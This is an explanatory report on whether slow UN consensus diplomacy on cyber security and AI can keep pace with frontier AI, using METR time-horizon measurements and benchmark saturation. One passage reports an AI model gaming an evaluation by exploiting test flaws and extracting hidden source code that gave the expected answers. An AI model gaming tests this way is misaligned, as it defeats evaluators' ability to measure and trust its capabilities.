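# Slow UN consensus and fast frontier AI: whether the difference in pace defeats global governance

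## What UN consensus processes are and what they are being asked to govern

The United Nations does most of its work on new technologies in the General Assembly, the only UN organ in which all 193 member states have a seat and a vote. Computer and network security has been on the Assembly's agenda since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, an online tracker of these talks. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer subject. In 2024 the Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and both produced their first results in the summer of 2026. In both fields states prefer to decide by consensus, which is slow, while the most capable AI systems change within months.

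### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, make recommendations on it to member states, and create subsidiary bodies. It decides most questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, but "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, require two thirds. It cannot order a state to change its conduct. Its binding powers mostly concern the UN's internal affairs, such as setting each member's share of the budget. A state that falls two full years behind on its payments ordinarily loses its vote.

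Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that all UN members have agreed to carry out, under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every Council member must keep a representative at headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet at short notice. But any decision beyond procedure needs nine votes and the concurrence of the five permanent members, so each of the five holds a veto. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly American and Chinese, and either government could veto a binding Council decision about those systems, however quickly the Council met.

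### Consensus, unanimity and the vote

UN diplomats use "consensus" more narrowly than its everyday sense of broad agreement. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that states reach consensus when none formally objects to a decision, and that asking for a vote counts as an objection. Consensus therefore means adoption without a vote, which a state can allow by staying silent even if it does not approve of the decision.

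Under majority voting, by contrast, states that vote no lose. A decision is unanimous if it is put to a vote and no state votes against it, even if some abstain. A decision can be unanimous without consensus, as at a 2018 UN conference on small arms. Two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, and the conference put those paragraphs to a vote, then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman point out that this result, though unanimous, was not consensus in the strict sense.

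The reverse is more common. Joining a consensus can mean little more than choosing not to block it, so a state can join while objecting to parts of the text. In July 2025 the United States let a UN report on cyber security pass by consensus, then dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the UN's development goals.

When a state objects, the outcome depends on the body's rules. According to UN legal opinions collected by the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, any full member of a body that follows the General Assembly's rules may insist on a vote, and the majority cannot refuse it. An objection there leads to a vote, which the objector may well lose. An objection blocks the text only where the rules formally limit the body to consensus. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, works under such a rule and has held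 no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

The Arms Trade Treaty failed under a consensus rule and was adopted by a vote days later. The final negotiating conference, in March 2013, required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. The legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts that Mexico argued the support of an overwhelming majority was enough, since the UN had no established definition of consensus. Russia called this a manipulation of consensus. The conference president ruled that a single state could block the treaty, so the conference did not adopt it. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

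Presiding officers have not always applied consensus so strictly. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the Mexican foreign minister, as chair, overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared consensus. In security talks, though, it is safer to assume that consensus gives every state a veto, because Ebo and Prizeman report cases in which one government's expert prevented a whole group from agreeing on a report.

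States put up with this because an Assembly resolution has no legal force. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, says that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, because states that did not vote for a recommendation are less likely to act on it. The gain is purely political, since in the view of the UN's lawyers a text has the same legal status whether it passed by consensus or by a vote.

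The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, including cyber security, is a large exception to the 80% figure. It voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session. Voting on security matters is thus ordinary at the UN, and the cyber talks run on consensus because states chose to run them that way.

### Norms, resolutions and treaties

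These three kinds of text place different demands on states. In the cyber talks, a norm is an agreed, voluntary and non-binding standard of how states should behave. The UN expert group that wrote the 2015 cyber norms expected them to reduce risks to peace and stability, but did not intend them to forbid anything that international law otherwise permits. A state that disregards a norm may face diplomatic consequences, but doing so does not by itself break the law.

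A resolution is a formal decision of a UN organ. General Assembly resolutions addressed to states are recommendations, but those about the UN's own organization take effect, which is how the Assembly creates new panels and working groups. Often a small group negotiates norms, and the Assembly then passes a resolution asking all states to be guided by them, as it did with the eleven cyber norms in 2015.

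A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and it does so in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, fixing its wording, and governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification (a further formal act of consent), signing does not yet bind the state, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. It only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. When the treaty enters into force, it becomes law for the states that have consented to it.

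The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by vote when a conference is blocked, but it cannot make states join the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations, and the treaty binds none of them.

### The UN bodies

The Assembly leaves most of the detailed work on cyber security and AI to other bodies, which differ more than their names suggest.

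A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small, temporary group. Governments appoint its members, and its formal task is to advise the UN Secretary-General. The GGEs on cyber security each met for a few week-long sessions, and they produced agreed reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. They could only make recommendations, and only when every expert agreed. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in practice such groups have increasingly turned into negotiations between governments.

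An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is also temporary, but it is "open-ended" in that any UN member may take part. The latest one on cyber security ran from 2021 to 2025 and met two or three times in most years. As the Assembly had instructed, it acted by consensus, adopting three progress reports and a final report that set out the design of its successor.

That successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum of all member states on the security of information and communications technology. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists twelve days of meetings for 2026: two in March for organisation, five in July for the main plenary and five in December for two thematic groups. A conference will review the arrangement every five years. Only states may negotiate and decide. Companies may apply to attend, but if one state objects to an applicant, the chair may consult informally for up to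 three months and needs consensus even to propose admitting it. At the organising session in March 2026, Russia, with support from China, Iran and others, argued that the thematic groups' leaders also needed approval by consensus. The European Union and many other states wanted the chair to appoint them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where the Panel wants them. The Panel's co-chairs may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel assesses evidence but does not make decisions for states. It announced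 that the launch of its preliminary report was scheduled for 1 July 2026.

The Global Dialogue, which the same resolution established, is an annual meeting on AI governance for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts two days at most. United Nations (2026) lists the first meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and the next for May 2027 in New York. Each meeting's two co-chairs draft its summary, so governments do not negotiate the text line by line. In 2027, the process is due to move closer to negotiation, as the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

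Consensus therefore affects the cyber forum and the AI bodies differently. The Global Mechanism negotiates, and one state can block it. The Panel and the Dialogue have no power to make rules, so a state has nothing to veto. States shaped these bodies earlier, when they wrote the terms of reference, which exclude military AI. The Assembly adopted those terms without a vote in August 2025 and may reconsider both bodies at its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027.

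### Frontier AI, and three ways of being late

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given date, so a model that belonged to it last year may not belong now, even if the model has not changed. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A chatbot's user can decide what to do with a bad answer, but an agent may act on its own error before its user sees it, possibly on somebody else's computers.

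States that find universal forums too slow can also form a minilateral initiative, in which a small, selected group of states cooperates outside those forums. A group of like-minded states did something similar in arms control. When talks on cluster munitions dragged on under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, they started their own negotiation, the Oslo Process.

Can bodies that meet once or twice a year and decide by consensus govern a technology that changes within months? The answer depends largely on what "too late" means, since it can refer to three different delays.

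The most familiar kind of delay is late agreement. States want a rule, or say they do, but take years to agree on a text. The Conference on Disarmament is the extreme case. In the cyber talks, seventeen years passed between Russia's 1998 draft resolution and the 2015 norms.

Late entry into effect is the delay between agreement on a text and the point when it governs anyone's behaviour. For a treaty, this is the time that ratification takes. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, and its parties held their first conference in August 2015. Norms need no ratification, so they should take effect faster, but they can still go unused. In July 2025, states could not agree on a voluntary checklist for putting the eleven cyber norms of 2015 into practice.

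A rule can also be out of date when it is adopted, and this depends less on how long the negotiation took than on how the rule is worded. Suppose that states spend three years on a rule about the answers that chatbots give to dangerous questions. If agents that carry out the dangerous tasks themselves have become common by then, the rule will not cover them, even if it is finished on schedule. A late rule, on the other hand, can still apply to new technology. Under one of the 2015 norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure by digital means. That norm came very late, but it covers an attack by an AI agent as well as one by a human hacker, because it describes the conduct without specifying the tool.

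The distinction matters because fixing one kind of lateness can leave the others in place. Majority voting would let states adopt a blocked text sooner, but those that voted against it could still decline to ratify it. A clause that lets experts revise a technical annex every year would keep a treaty current, but only if states had already agreed on the treaty.

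## How long the UN cyber norms took, and why

Between 2004 and 2025 the General Assembly set up six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) and two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) on cyber security. Four of the GGEs and both OEWGs agreed on reports, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a history of the 2021–2025 OEWG published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The other two GGEs ended without an agreed report.

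| Date | Step | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Russia introduces a draft resolution, and the Assembly adopts it on 4 December | Information security becomes a subject for the Assembly |
| July 2004 to July 2005 | GGE of 15 states | No agreed report |
| July 2010 | Report of a GGE of 15 states | The first agreed text, with a recommendation that states discuss norms |
| June 2013 | Report of a GGE of 15 states | International law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of digital technology |
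| June 2015 | Report of a GGE of 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2017 | GGE of 25 states | No agreed report |
| December 2018 | The Assembly votes to create an OEWG and a further GGE | The first cyber forum open to all states, and two parallel tracks |
| March 2021 | Report of the OEWG | The first report that every state could help to negotiate; principles for helping states that lack cyber skills |
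| Mid-2021 | Report of the last GGE, with 25 states | No new norms; a summing-up of known threats and advice on a permanent forum |
| July 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Annual progress reports of the 2021–2025 OEWG | A worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents; the outline of a permanent forum |
| 11 July 2025 | Final report of the same OEWG | The remaining rules for the Global Mechanism; no new norms |
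| 30–31 March 2026 | Organising session of the Global Mechanism | Confirmation that it decides by consensus; no agenda |
| 20–24 July 2026 | First plenary of the Global Mechanism | An agenda for 2026 and 2027 |

Up to 2015, each agreed report went further than the one before. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010) observed that states were reportedly developing digital tools for warfare and intelligence. It made five recommendations, all for more dialogue, information exchange or assistance. The next report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013), concluded that existing international law applies online and that states must not use proxies to commit unlawful acts. The 2015 group then wrote the eleven norms. Since then, nearly all the additions have concerned institutions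 and practical cooperation. Meyer (2026), an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, concedes in *Global Cyber Security*, a largely favourable assessment, that the 2025 report did not extend the 2015 norms.

### Did modest texts take a decade or more?

That depends on when the clock starts. The figures below are in years.

| Outcome | From the resolution of December 1998 | From the first GGE meeting in July 2004 | From the first agreed report in July 2010 |
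|---|---|---|---|
| First agreed report (July 2010) | 11.6 | 6.0 | – |
| International law applies (June 2013) | 14.5 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Eleven norms (June 2015) | 16.6 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Final OEWG report (July 2025) | 26.6 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Global Mechanism opens (March 2026) | 27.3 | 21.7 | 15.7 |

Counting from 1998 gives the longest duration, but it includes early years when nobody was negotiating norms. The Assembly passed a resolution every year and collected states' views, but the first expert group did not meet until July 2004. The eleven norms were finished eleven years after that meeting and less than five years after the first agreed report. The expert group that wrote them first met on 21 July 2014 and finished on 26 June 2015, so the drafting took eleven months.

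"A decade or more" fairly describes the whole effort but overstates the time diplomats need to write a text. The other two successful GGEs of that period were even quicker, taking about eight months in 2009–2010 and ten in 2012–2013.

The permanent forum is a better example of slowness than the norms are, because states spent more than a decade deciding where and how they would talk. The experts recommended regular dialogue on cyber security under UN auspices in 2013, and the Global Mechanism opened almost thirteen years later. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's volume instead traces the idea of such a dialogue with broad participation to the 2015 report, which still leaves nearly eleven years.

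### Time in session

The UN took eleven years to arrive at the eleven norms, but spent only 73 working days of that time in formal meetings. Based on the dates in the official reports, the four GGEs up to 2015 met for 20, 18, 15 and 20 working days.

The 2021–2025 OEWG met more often, holding eleven five-day sessions between December 2021 and July 2025. Those 55 days were roughly 4% of the days in that period. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 105 meetings and a little over 279 hours of recordings, or about seven ordinary working weeks. These hours include all the time in which every state could respond to every other in the formal meetings, but not the work delegates did between sessions, when they consulted informally and waited for instructions from their capitals.

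More meeting time would probably have helped, though the record gives little reason to think it would have been decisive. The GGE of 2004–2005 met for 20 days and agreed on nothing, while the GGE of 2012–2013 met for 15 and settled that international law applies. The OEWG had almost three times as many days as the group that wrote the eleven norms, and it added none. (It also had to satisfy 193 states, where the 2015 group had to satisfy twenty.)

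The Global Mechanism will have less formal meeting time than its predecessor, the OEWG, which had about fifteen days a year. It is to meet for ten, according to *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* by MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. It may also hold extra meetings between sessions.

### Gaps between mandates

No group was at work for about seven and a half of the eleven years between the first GGE meeting and the eleven norms of 2015. Each GGE ended with its mandate, and the Assembly then had to create another. More than four years passed between the last meeting of the failed group in July 2005 and the first meeting of its successor in November 2009. The later gaps lasted two years after the 2010 report and thirteen months after the 2013 report.

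Some of this waiting was deliberate. After the 2005 failure, the Assembly asked for another group in a resolution of its 2005–2006 session, but set the start for 2009. The 2015 experts suggested a new group for 2016 instead of asking to continue. The subject did not require these pauses, and a standing body would have avoided most of them.

Renewal also gave states regular chances to fight over the format of the talks. In December 2018 the Assembly adopted two competing resolutions within three weeks. A Russian-backed text created an OEWG by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and an American-backed text created a new GGE by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. At least 64 states must have voted for both. The two bodies then discussed largely the same issues until 2021, which was hard on small delegations.

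The dispute resumed before either process had finished. In 2020 the Assembly voted to set up the second OEWG while the first was still negotiating. In 2022, with the second OEWG under way, it again adopted two resolutions on what should follow. One envisaged a separate conference to create a permanent Programme of Action, a forum meant to focus on putting agreed norms into practice. The other called on states to settle the matter by consensus within the OEWG. The votes were quick, but in both years they left states with two rival tracks and no decision between them.

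### Technical learning

The 2004–2005 GGE failed to produce a report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005) attributes this to "the complexity of the issues involved". MP-IDSA says the group failed because the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed and most governments still regarded cyber security as a technical matter with little strategic importance.

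Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 changed that view, and MP-IDSA credits them with the creation of the later GGEs. The dates only partly support this, since the Assembly had scheduled the 2009 group before either attack. But the attacks may well explain why the group's fifteen experts were more willing to agree.

Delegates also needed time to learn. During the 2021–2025 OEWG, they took part in simulations and workshops on how international law applies to cyber operations and how to use the contact directory during an incident. UNIDIR's researchers found that statements became more specific as the sessions went on.

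With large language models, however, states recognised the problem quickly, and the delay came afterwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and delegates discussed the risks of such models in the cycle of sessions that began the following March. Some states objected that the subject lay outside the OEWG's mandate. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), states noted that these models make malicious activity easier for people with less skill, but they attached no specific measure to that observation.

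### Political disagreement

Two disputes have run through the talks, and each makes the other harder to settle.

One disagreement is whether to write new rules or carry out the existing ones. Russia, Iran and others want further norms and, eventually, a legally binding treaty. The United States, the European Union, South Korea and many others want states to apply the eleven existing norms first. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) recounts that in the OEWG's last week, Western delegations asked to delete paragraphs on additional norms, while Russia complained that the draft favoured implementation. Neither side got what it wanted, as the final text had softer language on new norms and no decision on the checklist for implementing existing ones. Singapore had tried to resolve the dispute by arguing that states cannot know which new norms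 they need until they have implemented the ones they have.

The other dispute is over how international law applies in cyberspace, though states have accepted since 2013 that it does. The laws of war apply in an armed conflict, and the right of self-defence applies in response to an armed attack, but many cyber operations do not clearly amount to either. Meyer therefore sees a "grey zone" that states have yet to work through case by case. In July 2025 the chair's draft included a thematic group on international law. The United States and several European governments feared that the group would be used to promote a treaty, and the next draft omitted it. African delegations replied, without success, that discussion does not commit anyone to a result.

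Political relations also help to explain why the 2017 group failed. The group had 25 members and held four sessions, the same number of sessions as the successful group before it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information*, 2017). MP-IDSA blames worsening relations among the major powers, particularly after Russian interference in the American election of 2016.

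The relative importance of these causes changed over time. Until 2015, most of the time passed between mandates, and the groups that did meet usually agreed within a year. After 2015, the process had more meeting time and wider expertise, but it produced a forum and a directory and no further norms. Political disagreement is the most plausible reason. It also lengthened the other delays, because states that disagreed about substance had reason to fight over which body should continue the work.

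### What UNIDIR found

In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, the closing chapter of the UNIDIR volume, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) examine why the 2021–2025 OEWG reached consensus at all. They give much of the credit to delegates, some of whom worked discreetly between opposing camps, and to the chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Gafoor sent delegations guiding questions before each session, and his step-by-step approach let states agree on some points without first settling all their differences. UN bodies also helped by writing background papers on request and training delegates.

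The design of the permanent forum shows this method most clearly. States began with two rival models, the Programme of Action and another OEWG. In 2023 they agreed to have one permanent forum without saying which model it would follow. In 2024 they agreed on most of its features, and in 2025 on the thematic groups and the name. States accepted the name "Global Mechanism" partly because it came from neither side's proposal.

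Dominioni and Persi Paoli also give three reasons why the results were modest. The argument over whether to focus on new rules or on implementation slowed the work on norms and international law. Wars and other crises made the talks harder, especially on threats. States were also cautious because they feared outside interference in matters of national jurisdiction. That fear showed most in the talks on confidence-building and capacity-building, which are supposed to be the easy parts of the agenda.

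The analysis draws on extensive evidence, including 3,210 statements by states. Its account of what helped the talks deserves more caution than its account of what hindered them, because UNIDIR trained delegates for the talks and lists its own support among the reasons they succeeded. UNIDIR also did no comparable study of the groups that failed in 2005 and 2017, so it cannot show that guiding questions or patient chairing caused the success.

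### An agenda that took sixteen weeks

The Global Mechanism has already had a small procedural delay. At its organising session on 30 and 31 March 2026, states could not agree on an agenda for the July plenary. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, spent the following weeks in consultations. On 29 June, still without an agenda, she circulated an indicative programme so that delegations could prepare. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), she put a revised agenda to the room on 20 July, heard no objection and declared it adopted.

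Sixteen weeks is a long time to spend on a list of topics, but the delay did less harm than it might seem. The plenary opened on the planned date and adopted the agenda in its first meeting. The agenda also covers 2027, so states don't need to negotiate another one next year. The main loss was time that the chair and delegations could have spent on substance between sessions.

A similar dispute in the OEWG lasted longer. Its organising session in June 2021 ended without a programme of work because states disagreed about admitting non-governmental organisations. The group still met and debated while the dispute continued. States reached a compromise in April 2022 and formally adopted it that July, at the third of the group's eleven sessions.

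### Permanence and the loss of the deadline

A permanent forum removes the gaps between mandates, but it may also remove the pressure to compromise. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, argues that expiring mandates forced states to compromise and that this pressure produced the OEWG's results. The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with annual meetings in the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Meyer gives 2031 as the provisional date of the first conference. The conference can change how the forum works, but the forum continues whatever the outcome. A state that dislikes a text can therefore lose little by waiting for the next year's meeting.

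The dates partly support this argument. The chairs of the 2010 and 2013 GGEs reported consensus on the final day of the final session, and the OEWG adopted its final report on the last day of its last session. But deadlines are not enough, because the groups that failed in 2005 and 2017 had them too. Consensus also does not require an expiring mandate, since the OEWG agreed on annual reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024, when its mandate still had one to three years to run. Expecting to adopt a report each year may put enough pressure on states by itself.

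EU Cyber Direct hopes for a similar effect from fixed meetings, where governments can ask one another what they have implemented since the last one. Delegations also no longer need to work out what will replace the current body, and they can take up technologies that did not exist when the mandate was written. The analysis acknowledges that it is unclear whether a review several years away focuses delegations as well as a session that ends within days.

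### What the slow process gained

Defenders of the process point out that it brought in states that had no seat in the early expert groups. Fifteen governments took part in the GGE of 2004–2005. At the OEWG, 77 states spoke at the first session, 92 at the ninth, which was the peak, and 88 at the last. The number of African speakers rose the most, from about eleven in the early sessions to as many as 22 later. Women made 37% of the interventions at the first session and 55% at the sixth. But slightly fewer Latin American and Western states spoke towards the end, and even at the peak more than half of the UN's members did not speak individually, though some of them joined group statements, which UNIDIR did not count.

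The larger forum did not make consensus rarer. Both OEWGs agreed on final reports, while two of the six GGEs failed to, even though they had 25 members or fewer. Eight bodies are too few to support a general rule, but their record is evidence against the assumption that a small group is always more likely to reach consensus.

The agreed language has also lasted. In July 2025 states reaffirmed the reports of 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, along with the eleven norms and the statement that international law applies. By then the full-scale war in Ukraine had lasted more than three years, and Ukraine's main supporters and Russia were all taking part in the talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July 2026 plenary that cyber security stood out among her responsibilities because states had regularly reached consensus on it in bad times. López added that multilateral progress comes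 more often in small steps than in moments of unanimity.

Critics reply that states could agree during a war because they agreed on so little. Digital Watch called the 2025 report watered down, but called the agreement itself a considerable feat. States expressed concern about commercial spyware but dropped proposals for oversight of the trade. They created a dedicated thematic group on capacity-building but postponed the fund that would have helped pay for it.

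Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) is harsher. Delegates reached consensus unusually early, by eleven in the morning on the last day, and the organisation, an advocate for human rights online, suspects that the text was simply the lowest common denominator. It also objects that the chair removed both earlier consensus language on international law and a reference to a 2024 Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations. The general statement of 2013 is still in the opening section of the UN group's final report, so the complaint is strongest about the details, which states had spent much of the previous four years discussing.

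The 2015 norms are more specific, but states often ignore them. Meyer writes that governments have widely planted malicious software in their adversaries' power grids, transport controls and water systems, which the norms are meant to protect. His organisation proposes that states review one another's compliance, as they do for human rights in the Human Rights Council. The Global Mechanism has no such procedure yet, and creating one would require consensus.

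## How much frontier AI changes within one diplomatic cycle

The Global Mechanism took sixteen weeks to settle an agenda, and the expert group of 2014–2015 took eleven months to write eleven norms. Whether this is too slow for frontier AI depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change is the time horizon, or the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

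### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

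The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress. If t is the length of a task, h the 50% time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, this can be written as:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon. If b is 1, for example, a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

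A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

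### Converting months of diplomacy into doublings

If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a process that lasts T months it grows by a factor of:

**2^(T/d)**

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete. The two ends of that range roughly correspond to different periods. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, lists a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days, or a little over four months, since 2023.

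Ten months separate the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 from the second in May 2027. Over that period, the time horizon would grow to about 2.7 times its starting length (2^(10/7)) if it doubled every seven months, or about 5.7 times (2^(10/4)) if it doubled every four. The table applies the same formula to other intervals in UN diplomacy.

| Interval | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
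|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the Global Mechanism's first agenda | 3.7 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| First to second Global Dialogue | 10 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| A drafting period as long as that of the eleven cyber norms | 11 | 3.0 times | 6.7 times |
| OEWG's final report to the Global Mechanism's first plenary | 12 | 3.3 times | 8.0 times |

These factors describe the length of tasks, so a factor of 5.7 does not mean "5.7 times as capable". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might be a larger or smaller improvement than going from eight hours to sixteen. The formula can show that a model will probably handle much longer tasks by the next meeting, but not how much more dangerous or useful it will be.

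### What happened between two cyber meetings

The OEWG adopted its final report in July 2025, and the Global Mechanism held its first plenary a year later. Over roughly the same length of time, the 50% time horizons METR measured for frontier models rose at least eightfold. OpenAI's o3, added to its measurements in April 2025, had a time horizon of just under two hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, had one of 16 hours or more. An eightfold increase in about thirteen months implies a doubling time of around four months.

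The two values are not strictly comparable, because METR moved to a larger set of tasks during the year and, in March 2026, corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The figure for o3 also varies by source. The original paper gives around 110 minutes, but the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an earlier METR value of 92 minutes.

A larger difficulty is that the test has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The problem had already appeared in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of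 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about thirteen times the bottom, a larger ratio than a full year of growth would produce at the fast end of the Panel's range. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how such runs were scored. METR considered none of these estimates a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

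In November 2026, METR published a new set of tests with a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities still grew exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast doubling times therefore apply best to work that a computer can check.

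### How quickly a test wears out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it saturates when the best models score so highly that their results no longer distinguish them. GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, went from new to nearly saturated in about three years. The best models answered 36% correctly in 2023, according to the UN Scientific Panel. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, puts the leading score at about 75% in December 2024 and 85% in late 2025. By mid-2026 it was around 95%.

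Three years is shorter than one five-year cycle of the Global Mechanism. If states had agreed in 2023 to define an unusually capable model by a GPQA score, most leading models would probably have passed that score before the first review. Thresholds based on computing power raise a related concern.

The score can also depend on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 with supporting software that other developers cannot use. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. A rule that cited the test without specifying the software would leave it unclear which score applied.

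### Do other measures show slower progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, appears to rise much more slowly. Epoch AI puts its growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At 14 points a year, the index would gain about 12 points between the two Dialogues.

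The index's slope is gentler mostly because of its scale. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that ratio, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The index adds points steadily while task length multiplies, but both are compatible with the same rate of progress, so the gentler slope is not in itself evidence of slower change.

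Using data on ordinary work inside AI companies, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the task length agents could handle at 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied.

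The same company's data suggest faster progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

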